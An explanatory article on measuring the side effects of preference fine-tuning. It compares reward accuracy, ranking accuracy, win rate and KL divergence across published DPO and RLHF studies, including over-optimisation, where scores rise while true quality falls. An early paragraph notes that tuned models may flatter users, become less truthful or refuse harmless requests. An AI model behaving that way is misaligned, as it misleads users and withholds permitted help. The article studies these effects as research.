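# Measuring the side effects of preference fine-tuning: training-set reward accuracy, held-out tests and why they disagree

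## What preference fine-tuning changes and what can be measured

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and, in most cases, to follow instructions. Developers then take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better, and adjust the model to favour answers like the better ones. Most chat assistants in public use have gone through some form of this. The method spread partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers they like than to write a good answer themselves.

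Preference fine-tuning also changes behaviour that the labels don't cover. A model that has learned to sound helpful may also become less truthful, quicker to refuse harmless requests, or more inclined to flatter the user. Researchers track these changes with several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same training run. Much of the disagreement arises from what the training procedure optimises and which texts each measure uses.

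### From preference pairs to a tuned model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the classic set-up people supply the labels, but labels can also come from other sources. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making advertising videos, bases its labels on business results. The chosen answer is the one associated with better performance under controlled delivery.

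Before they use any pairs, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The SFT model then serves as the reference model, the fixed point for measuring later change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a standard account of the whole sequence. It describes how the team built OpenAI's InstructGPT models from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The team first trained GPT-3 on example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt in a second set of 33,000, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to produce answers with high scores,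 on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the labels with the numbers. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

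Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a difference of 1 means that the rater picks the better answer about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 raises this to about 88%. To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which amounts to making the observed labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then maximises

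$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the tuned model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and KL a measure of how far apart the two are. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Without that price the tuned model could drift towards kinds of answers that never occurred in the reward model's training, where its scores mean little. The penalty also keeps the answers varied.

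Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the model that maximises the objective above has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it is expensive. Solving the equation for the reward gives

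$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels as soon as one takes the difference that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the language model, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big).$$

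Here $\Delta_w$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer. The two models are identical before the first training step, so both differences are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

The loss falls whenever the difference inside the brackets grows. This can happen because the chosen answer becomes more probable, because the rejected answer becomes less probable, or because both become less probable but the rejected one drops faster. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, the difference typically grows because training makes rejected answers less probable rather than chosen ones more probable.

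### Scoring texts that already exist

Several measures need nothing beyond the stored pairs and the probabilities that the two models assign to them. The basic quantity is the implicit reward of an answer,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is positive if tuning has made the answer more likely and negative if tuning has made it less likely. The reward margin of a pair is $\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$, exactly the expression inside the DPO loss. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Under RLHF the term refers to something else, because there a separate model hands out the rewards: reward accuracy then describes that reward model and not the language model that learned from it.

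Ranking accuracy leaves the reference model out. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define it as the share of pairs for which

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

They consider it the more practical of the two accuracies because users receive samples from $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio of two models, but they don't recommend it as a measure of quality. Length can distort it. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones, and in many datasets the chosen answer is the longer one. Dividing the log-probability by the length corrects for this, but it is unclear how to sample from a model according to length-corrected probabilities, so the corrected figure may have little bearing on what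 the model writes.

A single pair with invented numbers shows how much these measures can differ. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the reference model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer, as reference models often do. All logarithms are natural.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −45 | −5 |
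| Log-probability after tuning | −52 | −49 | −3 |
| Change | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The margin is 0.2, which is positive, so the pair counts as a success in reward accuracy. The loss has also fallen, from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(0.2)$, or 0.598. Yet the chosen answer is now $e^2$, or about 7.4, times less likely than before tuning. The rejected answer is about 55 times less likely, but it was so much more likely before tuning that the model still gives it about 20 times the probability of the chosen one. The pair therefore counts as a failure in ranking accuracy, and would continue to until its loss dropped to 0.474.

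Both results are correct. Reward accuracy measures whether the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the other answer since the reference model, while ranking accuracy measures whether it is now the more likely of the two. On this pair, the model has moved in the right direction but not far enough. Neither metric measures what happens to a third answer. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so if two answers lose probability, others gain it. The amount these two lose is negligible, because any particular text of some length has a tiny probability. But an update that lowers their probabilities also changes those of many similar answers and some dissimilar ones, and nobody has stored those answers.

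### Scoring what the tuned model writes

To evaluate the other answers, an evaluator has to sample some from the tuned model, typically one for each prompt in a set. The usual measure is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a comparison answer. The comparison answer may come from another model or from a dataset, and the judge may be a person or a language model.

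The choice of judge and the wording of the question both affect the measured preference rate. In their 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts by a DPO model with summaries by a model tuned through reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. Under the simpler instruction, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

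KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) also depends on the model's own answers. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The expression in the brackets is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$. KL divergence averages it over answers that the tuned model itself produces, whereas reward accuracy and reward margin use answers from a file. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers to test prompts after every 100 training steps and added up the divergence token by token. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from its reference, but not whether the model has become better or worse, so researchers usually plot it against some measure of quality. These plots show over-optimisation, the point past which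 further training raises the score that the model was trained for while true quality falls.

A theoretical argument supports evaluating a model on its own answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that a generalised form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and how often the model produces each answer. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy ignore this frequency, so they give a stored pair full weight even if it is very unlike anything the model would write.

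Win rate best reflects the preferences, but the preferences are incomplete. If judges like confident answers, a model that has become overconfident will win more often, and a loss of skill in translation won't change the win rate if no prompt asks for a translation. Detecting such changes requires an off-target test, which measures something the preference data were not meant to alter. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on public datasets for reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, and found that reinforcement learning had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several of them, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning removed much of the loss but made no large difference to how often the contractors preferred the answers, so only the off-target tests clearly distinguished the two versions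 of the model.

### How far the test lies from the training data

A reward accuracy of 90% means something different on pairs the model was trained on than on pairs it has not seen. Measures differ in how far their test data is from the training data and, independently, in whether they score stored texts or newly generated ones.

| | Training pairs or prompts | Held-out pairs or prompts of the same kind | A different task |
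|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of stored texts | Reward accuracy in a training log | Reward or ranking accuracy on a validation set | Multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of fixed options |
| Texts that the tuned model writes | Win rate on training prompts | Win rate on test prompts | Translation, factual questions, requests that the model should refuse |

All six combinations are possible, including some that one might not expect. For example, Chen and colleagues computed a win rate from 500 answers to prompts in the training set, though readers might assume that win rates use new prompts. Using training prompts was reasonable for comparing the win rate with ranking accuracy during training, but the result would be weak evidence of how a model treats new prompts.

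"Held-out" can also mean different things. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no test prompt came from a customer whose prompts were used in training. This is stricter than a random split, which could put near-identical requests from the same customer on both sides. They also held out contractors, dividing them into five groups and training reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular contractors, although all the contractors came through the same hiring process.

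Performance can drop further when the kind of input changes. When Rafailov and colleagues tested their DPO model for Reddit summaries on news articles, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against about 61% on held-out Reddit posts. Part of this gap may come from the reference summaries, since those for news are different texts and may be harder to beat. The model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 57% to 26% on the same change, so DPO still ranked higher. Summarising news is also closer to the training task than a test of truthfulness or arithmetic would be.

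### What training-set reward accuracy is good for

Developers see reward accuracy on the training pairs more often than any of the other measures because it takes almost no extra computation. Computing the DPO loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. Reward accuracy needs only one further comparison using the same four numbers. A win rate, by contrast, requires the model to write hundreds of answers and a judge to read them.

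Training tools log reward accuracy by default. Hugging Face's trainer records it every ten steps unless configured otherwise, along with the reward margin and the implicit rewards and log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. It doesn't evaluate on held-out pairs unless the user turns that on, so under the default settings every reward accuracy figure comes from training pairs. Together AI, which runs fine-tuning jobs for customers, also reports accuracy, together with KL divergence and the log-probabilities of both responses, and recommends using the log-probabilities to diagnose stalled runs.

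Training-set reward accuracy is useful for diagnosing faults in training. If it stays near one half after many steps, the model is not fitting the pairs, perhaps because the learning rate is too low. If it falls towards zero, someone has probably reversed a sign in the loss. If the margin stays at exactly zero, the model may be receiving identical text for both answers. Hugging Face's default settings can cause this fault because the trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, so a prompt of that length leaves no room for either answer. Such an error can show up in the training log within minutes, while an off-target test might take days to hint at it.

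Training-set reward accuracy does not detect some errors. If a script has swapped the labels throughout the dataset, the model will learn to prefer the worse answers and the reward accuracy will climb as usual. A very high value is also less impressive than people tend to think. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so some of the labels in such a dataset reflect one person's taste or a mistake, and a model that reproduces nearly all of the labels has learned the mistakes too.

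A small experiment in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) shows what reward accuracy can miss. Tang built 161 preference pairs from the successes and failures of a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated customer-service tasks, then tried 16 DPO settings. The three runs described in detail had reward accuracies of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.94. The run at 0.93 raised the average task score from 0.338 to 0.355 and became the deployed version. In the run at 0.91, the score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. The run at 0.94, which also had the widest margin, lost much of the model's earlier ability on airline and retail tasks. Reward accuracy did not track how well the runs turned out, but the average implicit reward of the chosen answers did. It was +0.03 in the successful run, −0.28 in the second and −1.16 in the worst.

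Tang's table does not separate training pairs from validation pairs, and the evidence covers one model on the same set of tasks that supplied the pairs. A negative reward for the chosen answers is also not necessarily a sign of damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out that if the reference model has had SFT on those answers, they are typical of what it writes, so almost any movement away from it will make them less likely on average. In their experiments with summaries, the win rate at first rose as the chosen answers became less probable, and fell only after that drop in probability passed a certain size. A negative reward is still a sensible reason to look at the model's own answers.

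### When a change counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change in behaviour that the tuning caused and its designers did not intend. Scores alone cannot establish either the cause or the intent. For example, longer answers are a side effect if the designers wanted better answers of the same length, but an intended result if they wanted more detail. Evidence that the tuning caused the change depends on what the tuned model is compared with.

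InstructGPT was made from GPT-3 by SFT and then reinforcement learning, so it can be compared with either GPT-3 or the SFT model. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time and to the SFT model's 73% of the time. Only the second figure isolates the effect of preference tuning. The losses on reading comprehension and translation are relative to GPT-3, so they include any effects of SFT. That total is useful for deciding whether to replace GPT-3 with InstructGPT, but testing whether preference tuning does harm requires a comparison with the SFT model, because a drop from the base model may have happened before preference tuning began.

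Implicit reward and KL divergence both compare the trained model with a baseline, the reference model. By default, Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it was when DPO began as the reference. Neither measure will therefore show an unwanted behavior that the model learned during SFT and kept, because both models share it.

The same fact makes reward accuracy hard to use for before-and-after comparisons. Before tuning, every implicit reward is zero and every pair is a tie, so the SFT model has no meaningful reward accuracy. *AgenticGen* reports that what it calls preference accuracy rises from 50.18% for the SFT model to 57.41% after DPO, but it computes the first number from plain sequence likelihood and the second from the implicit reward. Under these rules, the pair in the worked example would count as wrong before tuning and right afterwards, although the model gives the rejected answer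 a higher likelihood both times. Some of the gain may be real, but part of it could come from the change of rule.

A third possible baseline is a model trained with a different preference-tuning method. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) presents MMPO, an alternative to DPO, and compares the two by win rate and on LM Harness, a collection of standard ability tests. DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ achieved the highest single win rate on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark but scored 1.5% lower than MMPO on the ability tests. This comparison helps a developer choose between the methods, but it doesn't show whether DPO reduced the model's abilities, because the same gap would appear if DPO had left them unchanged and MMPO had improved them.

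## Direct preference optimisation on dialogue and summaries: reward accuracy against win rate

In 2024 two research groups trained language models with DPO and, during the same runs, recorded some measures on stored pairs and others on answers the models wrote. Chen and colleagues used dialogue from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of over-optimisation, used summaries of Reddit posts. Both groups saw the win rate rise and then fall, and the measures on stored pairs gave no usable warning in either case.

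### Ranking accuracy in released models

Chen and colleagues first tested models that other developers had released. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of six preference datasets and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer. On the validation splits, preference-tuned models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO had ranking accuracies below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

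The same tables include the SFT versions of two of the DPO models. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, Zephyr's ranking accuracy was 46.2% before DPO and 46.5% after it, while Tülu 2's went from 46.7% to 46.1%. Both changes are smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.6 points on 1,000 pairs. Length explains much of the low accuracy. On Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit answers, both DPO models ranked only 23.4% of test pairs correctly, and dividing by length raised this to 42.5% for Zephyr and 45.3% for Tülu 2. Scores were much higher on one synthetic dataset, where Zephyr reached 79.6%, but GPT-2, a small model from 2019 without any preference tuning, also reached 65.9%.

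A low ranking accuracy could simply be what the objective asks for. The KL penalty holds the tuned model near its reference model, and if the reference ranks many pairs wrongly, even perfect tuning may leave some of them wrong. Chen and colleagues calculated how many. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model $e^{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)} = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and substituting this into the formula for the optimal model gives

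$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Perfect tuning ranks the pair correctly if the right-hand side is greater than 1. In the background section's worked example, the reference model gave the rejected answer $e^5$ times the probability of the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.1$, perfect tuning would correct this ranking if more than 62% of raters preferred the chosen answer. With $\beta = 1$, more than 99.3% would have to prefer it.

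The share of pairs that pass this test is the idealised ranking accuracy. Computing it requires several votes on each pair, which few datasets publish, so Chen and colleagues used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. Since the $\beta$ used to train many released models is unknown, they tried five values between 0.01 and 10. The table gives the median accuracy across these values.

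| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised | Ranking accuracy, length-corrected | Idealised, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points, so the KL penalty is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. But they overstate how badly the tuning went. The idealised figure assumes perfect tuning on the pairs used in the test, and the released models may never have seen those pairs, so some of the gap could be an ordinary failure to generalise. Four votes also give only a crude estimate of $\alpha$.

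### How the loss falls while rankings stay wrong

To remove the doubt about training data, Chen and colleagues trained their own versions of GPT-2, the open research model Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each. They tracked how the models ranked 1,000 pairs from the training set. In the Pythia run that they describe most fully, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when validation loss reached its lowest point. Until then, the loss had fallen mostly because the margin grew on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

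The explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Let $c$ be the size of the reference model's error on a pair, that is, the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen one, so that $c$ is positive if the reference ranks the pair wrongly. Let $s$ be the tuned model's lead for the chosen answer, its log-probability minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss on the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s + c)\big).$$

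The tuned model ranks the pair correctly when $s$ is at least zero, which means that $s + c$ is at least $c$. Since $-\log\sigma$ falls steadily as its argument grows, this is the same as

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

This is the paper's Theorem 4.1, which gives the loss the pair has to reach, based on the reference model's error. In the worked example $c = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so the threshold is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The loss was 0.598, below the starting value of 0.693 but still above the threshold.

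The threshold drops quickly as the error grows. These values again use $\beta = 0.1$:

| Reference model's error $c$ | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct |
|---|---|
| −5 (already correct) | 0.974 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

An error of 20 is not extreme for a long answer, because small differences in log-probability add up over tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs in HH-RLHF were substantially longer than the easy ones. The model has to make up the full $c$ units of log-probability whatever the value of $\beta$, which only determines what the loss is once it has.

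High reward accuracy is much easier to achieve, because $s + c$ only has to be above zero. Suppose the reference model ranks half of a dataset wrongly with $c = 5$ and the other half correctly with $c = -5$, and training then raises $s$ by 4 for every pair. The average loss drops from 0.693 to 0.513 and reward accuracy is 100%, but ranking accuracy is still 50%. Raising $s$ by one more unit would lower the loss only to 0.474 but bring ranking accuracy to 100%, because the definition counts ties as correct. In real datasets, the reference model's errors vary widely in size, so ranking accuracy changes more gradually, but a training log can still show a healthy loss when the rankings have hardly changed.

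### The win rate drops before the held-out loss does

To test whether ranking accuracy is connected to what the model writes, Chen and colleagues had Pythia 2.8B answer 500 prompts at successive points in DPO training. A GPT-4 judge from the AlpacaEval benchmark compared the answers with those of the reference model. Early in training, the win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. Once the model's weights had moved a certain distance from their starting values, the ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

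The win rate declined while the loss was still falling on both the training pairs and held-out pairs from the same dataset. In ordinary overfitting, the loss on new data begins to rise. The plotted run ends at the lowest validation loss, so a developer watching that loss would have seen no reason to stop earlier and would have selected a model past its best win rate.

Chen and colleagues then varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying $c$ in the loss by a constant $\gamma$. They tried nine values from 0 to 2, where $\gamma = 1$ is ordinary DPO. Changing $\gamma$ changes both the threshold, which becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$, and the starting loss. On the pair in the worked example, the loss starts at 0.974 and has to reach 0.693 if $\gamma = 0$, while with $\gamma = 2$ it starts at 0.474 and has to reach 0.313. The distance in log-probability is 5 units in both cases,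 but the higher loss under a small $\gamma$ makes training push harder on wrongly ranked pairs. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher, just above the value for ordinary DPO, whereas a small $\gamma$ should have been an advantage if correct rankings made for better answers. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability that the model acquired in pre-training, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

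The 500 prompts came from the training set, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the decline. The peak may come at a different point on new prompts. An appendix repeats both plots for the test set, but Chen and colleagues say their work describes behaviour on the training data and are wary of extending it to other data.

### Sixty-three runs on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues do test on new prompts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries. With three objectives and seven values of $\beta$, this made 63 combinations. A small $\beta$ allows a large KL divergence. They ran all evaluations, including loss, reward accuracy and win rate, on 256 prompts held out from training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models' summaries against human-written ones, in random order.

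The three objectives are different functions of the same reward margin $m$:

- DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, which always falls a little further if the margin grows.
- SLiC minimises $\max(0, 1-m)$, which stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches 1.
- IPO minimises $(m-1)^2$, which penalises margins above 1 as well as below it.

Under all three, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference increased. Runs with a loose KL constraint typically did best after a quarter of the data, or about 180 training steps, and got worse as the divergence continued to grow. Training for one full pass through the data, a common and seemingly cautious choice, would have gone well past the best model.

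IPO over-optimised least, as its designers had predicted from theory, and with the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC performed much like DPO even though its loss also stops rewarding margins above 1. Removing the incentive for larger margins may therefore not be enough unless the loss also penalises them. The smallest model drifted furthest from its reference model under the same constraint and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

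Rafailov and colleagues fitted the humps with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and the win rate replaces true quality $R$. The derivative, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the curve peaks. The curve returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular equation.

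In the same runs, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fit the preferences better and write better summaries. Among models of the same size, neither reward accuracy nor loss predicted win rate. The accuracies were measured on held-out prompts, so memorisation of the test pairs doesn't explain this result.

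### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate

Lily Zhang and Rajesh Ranganath took up both results in *Preference learning made easy* and gave two reasons for the mismatch. One is that DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. Consider a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, where A is somewhat better than B and C is far worse than either. The stored pairs contain only A and B, always with A as the chosen answer. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the argument:

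| | A | B | C | DPO loss ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| Tuned model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.609 |

The loss has improved, and reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are both 100%, yet the model now writes the worst answer nine times out of ten. A win rate or the KL divergence (3.8 here) would reveal this because both depend on the answers the tuned model gives, but validation on held-out A–B pairs would not.

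Rafailov and colleagues also point out that very different models can reach the lowest possible loss. Preference data often contain contradictions because raters disagree. If one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives the two equal probability, the loss is lowest when the tuned model does the same. The tuned model can do this by giving each answer half the probability, or by giving both the same tiny share and almost all the rest to a third answer, C. There are far more possible answers than there are pairs in any dataset, so the data leave a great deal undetermined. To study the effect on training, they built an artificial task in which a small network chooses a path through a tree, and tuned the network on a single preference between two paths. Tuning with DPO, IPO and SLiC in each case gave substantial probability to paths that were not in the preference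 data. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine the outcome.

Fresh answers would seem to solve the problem, but Zhang and Ranganath's other reason applies even then. Suppose that training constantly samples new answers from the current model and compares them with answers from the reference, using the exact preference of the raters each time. In their example, raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, and the reference model rarely writes A. With $\beta = 1$ the figures work out as follows (the paper prints different values, with the same ordering):

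| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Model 2 writes the best answer eight times as often as Model 1 and wins far more comparisons, but it has the higher loss because of how it treats B and C. Raters slightly prefer B to C, but Model 2 almost never writes B, and its implicit rewards give B only a 0.4% chance of being preferred to C. The DPO loss is very high for such confident errors. Comparisons between B and C are only a tenth of all comparisons, but they contribute 0.33 of Model 2's loss of 0.86. They hardly affect the win rate, because Model 2 usually writes A.

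DPO also aims to keep the model near its reference, so a lower loss could reduce KL divergence even if it doesn't raise the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath construct a further pair of models in which it does neither. The model with the lower loss (0.59 against 0.64) has a slightly lower win rate and a slightly higher KL divergence. These differences are tiny, around 0.01, but one counterexample is enough to refute the rule that a lower loss always improves at least one of the two measures. This result is consistent with the derivation of DPO, which shows that, given ideal data, the model with the lowest possible loss is optimal under the RLHF objective. But real training stops well before that point, and until then the loss is an unreliable guide to which of two checkpoints is better. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate.

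Their own experiments add some support. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on OpenAssistant, another dialogue dataset, and used the same judge model to relabel all the preferences and measure the win rates. In the 2024 studies, people had labelled the pairs and GPT-4 scored the results, so differences between human and GPT-4 preferences could have lowered the win rate. Using one judge for both steps removes that possibility. DPO did about as well as theory predicted with strong regularisation but fell short with weak regularisation, even though the theoretical optimum is better in that case. In methods that directly optimise some form of win rate, a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate on test data, so the disconnect between loss and win rate is not a general feature of preference tuning.

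### Length and the judge

Almost all the win rates in the 2024 experiments depend on GPT-4, which may favour long answers. Earlier work found that DPO models write longer answers as training goes on, without a matching gain in win rate after a certain point. Answer length therefore needs to be ruled out as an explanation for the humps.

A judge's bias towards long answers is a poor explanation for the decline in win rate. If answers keep getting longer and the judge favours long ones, the bias should raise the win rate late in training, and the true fall would be steeper than the measured one. The initial rise is more doubtful, since part of it could be due to length. Because long chosen answers lower ranking accuracy, length can raise the win rate while lowering ranking accuracy, without any change in quality.

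Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of DPO that penalises length on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its length-corrected win rates were higher, but it also over-optimised, possibly more than standard DPO, and it did worse than standard DPO at low KL divergence. They also measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward on the models' own answers to held-out prompts. Length was a better predictor in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and under tight KL constraints than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL constraint relies on the simplest pattern in the preferences. If that is right, a tight constraint protects against the late decline but makes the early gains more likely to come from longer answers.

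The small samples also add noise. A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, and a reward accuracy from 256 pairs is no more precise. This noise can hide a weak correlation between the two, but it is less likely to hide a strong one, since the same win rates follow a clear curve when plotted against KL divergence. The safest reading is that reward accuracy may be related to win rate, but too loosely to show which of two checkpoints is better.

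### Other models and later uses of reward accuracy

Rafailov and colleagues also found the hump beyond Pythia and Reddit posts, when they trained Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and with SLiC. But no model in either study had more than about 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues trained on only one dataset. Over-optimisation became milder as models grew from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, so the peak may come later in much larger models. Theorem 4.1 and the counterexamples show that the measures can disagree in a model of any size, but experiments are needed to find out how often and by how much they disagree in large ones.

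Newer tests of the implicit reward have moved further from the training data. *RMGAP* (2026) measures how well reward models handle diverse preferences. On its pairs, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, an openly released DPO model, had an average accuracy of 55.4%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a dedicated reward model of similar size, reached 70.0%. DPO evidently did not make this language model good at judging answers in general, though a model that judges answers poorly can still write good ones. Chen and colleagues note that a model could also learn to classify preference pairs very well and still produce poor text.

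Some developers still treat accuracy on pairs as evidence that DPO has worked. *AgenticGen*, the advertising system whose accuracy figures mixed two scoring rules, reports a rise from 49.72% to 56.48% for choosing an advertising strategy and from 50.64% to 58.34% for writing a draft, and concludes that the training provides effective supervision. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct, which gives any untuned reference model exactly 50%. From that baseline, the average gain in *AgenticGen* would still be 7.4 points. A larger problem than the mixed scoring rules is that accuracy does not show whether the drafts improved. In the Reddit experiments, models of the same size with similar reward accuracies could lie on either side of the peak in win rate.

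## Likelihood displacement: the training pairs are learned and refusals are lost

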